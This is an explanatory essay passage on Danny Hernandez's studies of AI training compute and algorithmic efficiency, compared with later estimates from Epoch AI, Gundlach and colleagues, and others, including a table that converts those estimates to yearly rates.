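The brain calculation gives the date when human-level AI might be cheap, but Grace pointed out that somebody might pay a billion dollars to build it sooner. OpenAI had just found that companies were spending far more on AI than falling prices would explain. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, estimates the training compute behind well-known AI systems. Hernandez did the analysis with his colleague Dario Amodei as his first project at the company.

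Where possible, the team counted the operations needed to process one training example, then multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. They used both methods for AlexNet, getting about 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations from the first and 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> from the second. They aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough when the total grows by a factor of 300,000.

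Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself to play Go, about five years later, training compute grew roughly tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law alone would have produced about a sixfold increase over the period. The team later added older systems going back to 1959 and found that, until 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. Booms and slumps in AI funding had hardly affected that trend.

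The team chose systems that used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the largest projects, not AI research as a whole. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet.

Better chips explain part of the growth in compute, but most of it came from using more chips. Until 2014 most projects used between one and eight graphics processors. By 2016 the largest used up to 100, though with diminishing returns. Researchers then found ways to divide the work among many more chips, and companies were willing to pay for them. In the episode by Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez credited AlexNet with starting this. In his account, earlier learning systems had never been useful enough to justify spending more, and AlexNet made it clear that neural networks would make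 money. AlexNet came just as the growth of compute changed pace, though by Grace's measure it was not a jump in image recognition.

Hernandez took the result as only a modest reason to expect faster progress. If compute had been driving progress and the spending stopped, progress would slow. He still leaned toward expecting faster progress because nobody knows how much compute any particular ability requires, and the next tenfold increase might be enough for an important one. He gave the example of the human brain, which he thought was mostly a chimpanzee's brain scaled up about four times, though he acknowledged that people dispute this. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to their greater scale, which supports his view that compute matters.

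Hernandez thought Moore's law mattered more than spending in the long run. A company can raise its spending quickly for a few years, but over twenty or thirty years the price of computation makes the bigger difference. Specialised AI chips might add a large one-off gain. He was unsure what the trend would do next. Ordinary processors kept pace with Moore's law from 1960 until around 2000, then improved more slowly. That slowdown could be temporary, because engineers had often replaced a technology when it stopped improving.

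### How long the growth could last

Koehler raised the objection that training was becoming so expensive that companies might soon refuse to pay for it. In its analysis, OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. It argued that the limits were still far away, because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware and companies already needed large numbers of chips to run their finished systems.

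But tenfold annual growth uses up that room quickly. Even if Moore's law continued, spending on hardware would have to grow about sevenfold a year to sustain it. At that rate, a $5 million purchase would become a $1 trillion one in just over six years, by about 2024. OpenAI was careful to predict only that the trend could continue for "several more years".

Growth did slow, but much less than the objection suggested. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. That multiplies compute by about 16,000 over six years, compared with a million at tenfold annual growth and eight under Moore's law. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since OpenAI's included game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero. Still, extending the 2018 trend to 2026 would have greatly overestimated training compute,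 though expecting a return to Moore's law would have underestimated it by even more.

Companies kept paying for compute, partly with investors' money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on compute in 2024, when its revenue was about $3.7 billion.

Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely either. According to Epoch AI, the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run's share of new capacity will have to double every year. Eventually training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Once spending on chips stops rising faster than the economy, most of the remaining growth will have to come from cheaper computation, the trend Hernandez thought mattered most.

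## Measuring algorithmic progress by retraining old results

Training compute can grow without anybody having a new idea, so its growth doesn't show how much better methods have improved AI. Researchers usually announce a better method by reporting a record, such as a new network that labels 93% of test pictures correctly when the old one labeled 92%. In the episode by Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez said such records are hard to interpret, because every task has its own scale and the new network may just be bigger. Computer scientists judge older kinds of algorithm, such as those that sort lists, by how many operations they need to do the same job. Hernandez applied this standard to neural networks.

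### The experiment

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked out how much compute later networks need to do what AlexNet did in 2012. They kept the data the same by training every network from scratch on ImageNet. They also fixed the target at 79.1% accuracy, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each one reached the target, and calculated the cost:

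training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set of 1.28 million pictures. Every network uses the same number of pictures, so only the operations per picture and the number of epochs affect the comparison. AlexNet took 0.77 billion operations per picture and 90 epochs, which multiply to 69.3. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took 0.39 billion operations and 4 epochs, which multiply to 1.56. It therefore needed 44 times less compute.

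Most of that reduction in compute came from needing fewer epochs. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used more than twice as many operations per picture as AlexNet but reached the target in 8 epochs, so it needed about a quarter of the compute overall. A more accurate network is not always more efficient, though. VGG-11 eventually outperformed AlexNet but needed more compute to reach AlexNet's level.

The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper. Hernandez told Koehler that AI researchers tended to expect better algorithms to produce about a tenfold gain.

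The exact figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, which is still well ahead of Moore's law. Many networks hit the target at exactly epoch 31, when the training schedule suddenly cut the size of the adjustments to their weights, and smoothing the schedule often made a network look two to four times more efficient. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and found that the compute needed halved every 17 months, almost the same rate.

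Hernandez gave Koehler the lower figure of 25-fold because he wanted to combine the result with his earlier study of training compute, which ended in 2018. The most efficient network by then was ShuffleNet, which needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet, and EfficientNet came a year later.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. It accounts for the fact that an operation achieves more as algorithms improve, and OpenAI's summary of the work compares it to adjusting dollars for inflation. The largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million.

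Suppose that someone in 2018 could add compute, data and some tuning to the methods of 2012, but no new ideas. The product implies that they would have needed 25 times the compute of the largest 2018 runs to match those runs. This assumes that a saving measured on AlexNet's task, which was tiny by 2018 standards, also applies to enormous runs, most of which trained systems to play games or process language. It also assumes that the old methods would have kept improving with scale. Hernandez said that old systems sometimes "fall off a cliff", meaning that no realistic amount of compute would get them to the new level. In those cases the multiplier hardly means anything. He and Brown described this part of their paper as more speculative than the rest.

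Hernandez concluded that nobody can model AI progress with compute alone or algorithms alone, because the two effects multiply and are close in size. This puzzled Koehler, since 25 is far less than 300,000. Because the effects multiply, it is fairer to compare doublings. The 25-fold gain from algorithms is between four and five doublings, and the 300,000-fold gain from compute is about 18, so algorithms contributed about a fifth of the growth. Hernandez replied that 25 was a lower bound, which could sometimes be too low by a factor of 100 or 1,000. If it were too low by a factor of 1,000, algorithms would account for about 15 doublings, which is close to 18. His claim that the effects are close in size therefore depends on how far the true gain from algorithms exceeds 25.

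### Is the gain a floor?

Hernandez called 25-fold a floor mainly because the experiment counts only savings made after AlexNet, and leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier systems. He and Brown suggested that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. The logic is sound, but the 1,000 is a guess, and testing it could be prohibitively expensive.

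His other reason was that some fields had moved faster, especially translation. Seq2Seq, an older system, took about 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train. The transformer took 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through training, a saving of 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>), or 61-fold, in three years. This compares only two systems, one of them a famous breakthrough, so it can't show how often such gains occur. Hernandez and Brown also found an eightfold gain in Go within a year and a fivefold gain in the video game Dota 2 within two months, but in each case a single group was refining its own system.

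The 25-fold estimate may also be too high for AI as a whole. The tasks in the paper had attracted a lot of investment, and everyone agreed AI had improved on them. Hernandez and Brown accepted that the same techniques might bring only small gains elsewhere, such as on some reasoning tasks. The estimate is therefore more plausible as a minimum for popular tasks than for AI in general.

### Estimates from published models

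Most later studies collected published models instead of retraining any. They noted each model's date, compute and score, and used statistics to estimate how much compute a year of better methods saves.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for ImageNet and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. They thought Hernandez and Brown had found a slower rate partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, but may need vastly more for a hard one. In their model, the halving time drops from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy on the first guess to less than a month at 88%. That supports Hernandez's view of his figure as a floor. But AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure, and their model's halving time at 60% is already half of his, so the choice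 of target can't explain the whole difference.

Hernandez had suggested that language might be improving faster than vision. Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability, and its main estimate was a sixfold reduction in compute each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year. He included gains from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Most estimates capture these gains poorly.

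These faster rates rest on weak data. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that if developers with better methods tend to train on less data, the statistical estimates will understate the benefit of scale and attribute too much improvement to the passing of time. Whitfill's preliminary estimate is that the rate for language models is about nine times too high, which would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years. That would be slower than a twofold gain every five years, which Hernandez and Brown gave in 2020 as an example of what would convince them that algorithmic progress had slowed.

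### Scale and data

Retraining avoids this bias because the experimenter chooses the data and compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, reduced it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold.

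They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, so Hernandez's 61-fold gain in translation looks realistic. Extending the trend to 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data.

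This is a problem for the calculation of effective compute, which assumes that the algorithmic gain is the same at every scale. If the gain grows with scale, a figure from AlexNet's small task will tend to be too low for the largest runs, as Hernandez believed. But part of the apparent algorithmic progress would then come from increasing compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing. The evidence is limited, since the largest networks in the experiment had only 29 million weights and the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation.

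Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, reports the recent experiment most like Hernandez's. It trained small models on different combinations of training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better methods reduced it only 3.7-fold. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters attribute to algorithms comes from better data.

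Hernandez's result doesn't have this problem, because every network learned from the same pictures. Many of the faster estimates for language mix gains from better algorithms with gains from better data. They can also include models that learned from a larger model's output. Training these models seems to take little compute because the larger model's compute isn't counted.

The table converts the estimates to yearly rates. Moore's law would be 1.4.

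| Source | Subject | Method | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | Retraining | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | Statistics on published models | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language | Statistics on published models | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language | Statistics on published models | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
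| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023 | Retraining, extended to larger scales | 2.1-fold |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Language, 2019–2025 | Retraining at small scale | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Language, including post-training | Judgement | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The retraining studies give the lowest rates, and the newest study's rate nearly matches Hernandez's. The higher rates could still be right, because small experiments miss gains that appear only at scale, and these studies left out post-training. Nearly every estimate is at least as fast as his, so his rate is a reasonable floor for the largest models, though Whitfill's correction could overturn that. His claim that algorithms outpace Moore's law also holds for the largest models. It is doubtful for small ones, where Gundlach and colleagues suggest a gain of perhaps 20-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law.

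If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, effective compute will grow about 500-fold in three years at the lowest rate in the table and 125,000-fold at Epoch AI's best guess. The rate of efficiency gains also matters for the feedback loop that Grace discussed, in which AI speeds up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether better software alone could keep such a loop accelerating. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about the answer, more than all its other inputs combined.

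Hernandez's broader claim that a model of AI progress needs both compute and algorithms still holds, but compute has contributed more at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given performance 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, while the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. Measured in doublings, algorithms again contributed about a fifth of the combined gain.

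Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Hernandez's method measures this kind of progress best, because it tracks how quickly something AI can already do becomes cheap enough for more people to build.

### What the measure leaves out

A fall in the compute needed to match old results doesn't show how quickly AI is becoming more capable or valuable. Koehler asked whether exponential growth in compute was producing only linear progress, as seems to happen in some sciences. Hernandez thought economic value was growing exponentially. In his view, neural networks were worth practically nothing in 2008, but by 2020 a language model was helping with perhaps 15% of Google searches. He thought even a 0.1% improvement to a trillion-dollar company was worth a lot. He also said that private investment in AI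 start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Koehler objected that investment is an input, so it can't show what the inputs achieve.

For capabilities, Hernandez said the question has no clear answer until someone chooses a unit. He suggested asking researchers which result in a pair was more impressive, and he expected to find impressive results arriving at a constant rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now provides a useful unit. It estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so by this measure capability on software and research tasks is growing exponentially. OpenAI's revenue shows that economic value has also grown, but not whether that growth is exponential.

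Hernandez also wanted people to take seriously the case that AI progress was slow. He thought the best argument for it was that researchers mostly measured progress on problems that weren't the most important. Breakthroughs as big as the transformer came only once every several years, and if AI needed many more of them, it had a long way to go. He gave this view some weight alongside his own focus on compute.

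The premise about breakthroughs has held up well, since Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain in language models to two changes. The conclusion has not held up as well, because companies got far more out of the transformer by scaling it up. Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, a contribution the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, and that problem is hard to dismiss as unimportant.

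People who think progress is slow often point to sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a system needs to learn something. Hernandez considered it one of the most interesting things to watch. For some problems the world has only ten or a hundred examples, and a system that had to see every task a thousand times would be as frustrating to work with as a new colleague who did. His own experiment provides little evidence about sample efficiency, because EfficientNet needed far fewer passes through ImageNet than AlexNet but still learned from the same 1.28 million pictures.

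He knew of a few encouraging results, such as a system that learned to write the characters of an alphabet from about as few examples as a person needs, but he saw no clear trend. There is still no clear trend six years later. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks developers have mainly supplied broader and better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the need for data will slow a rapid acceleration of AI but probably won't stop it.
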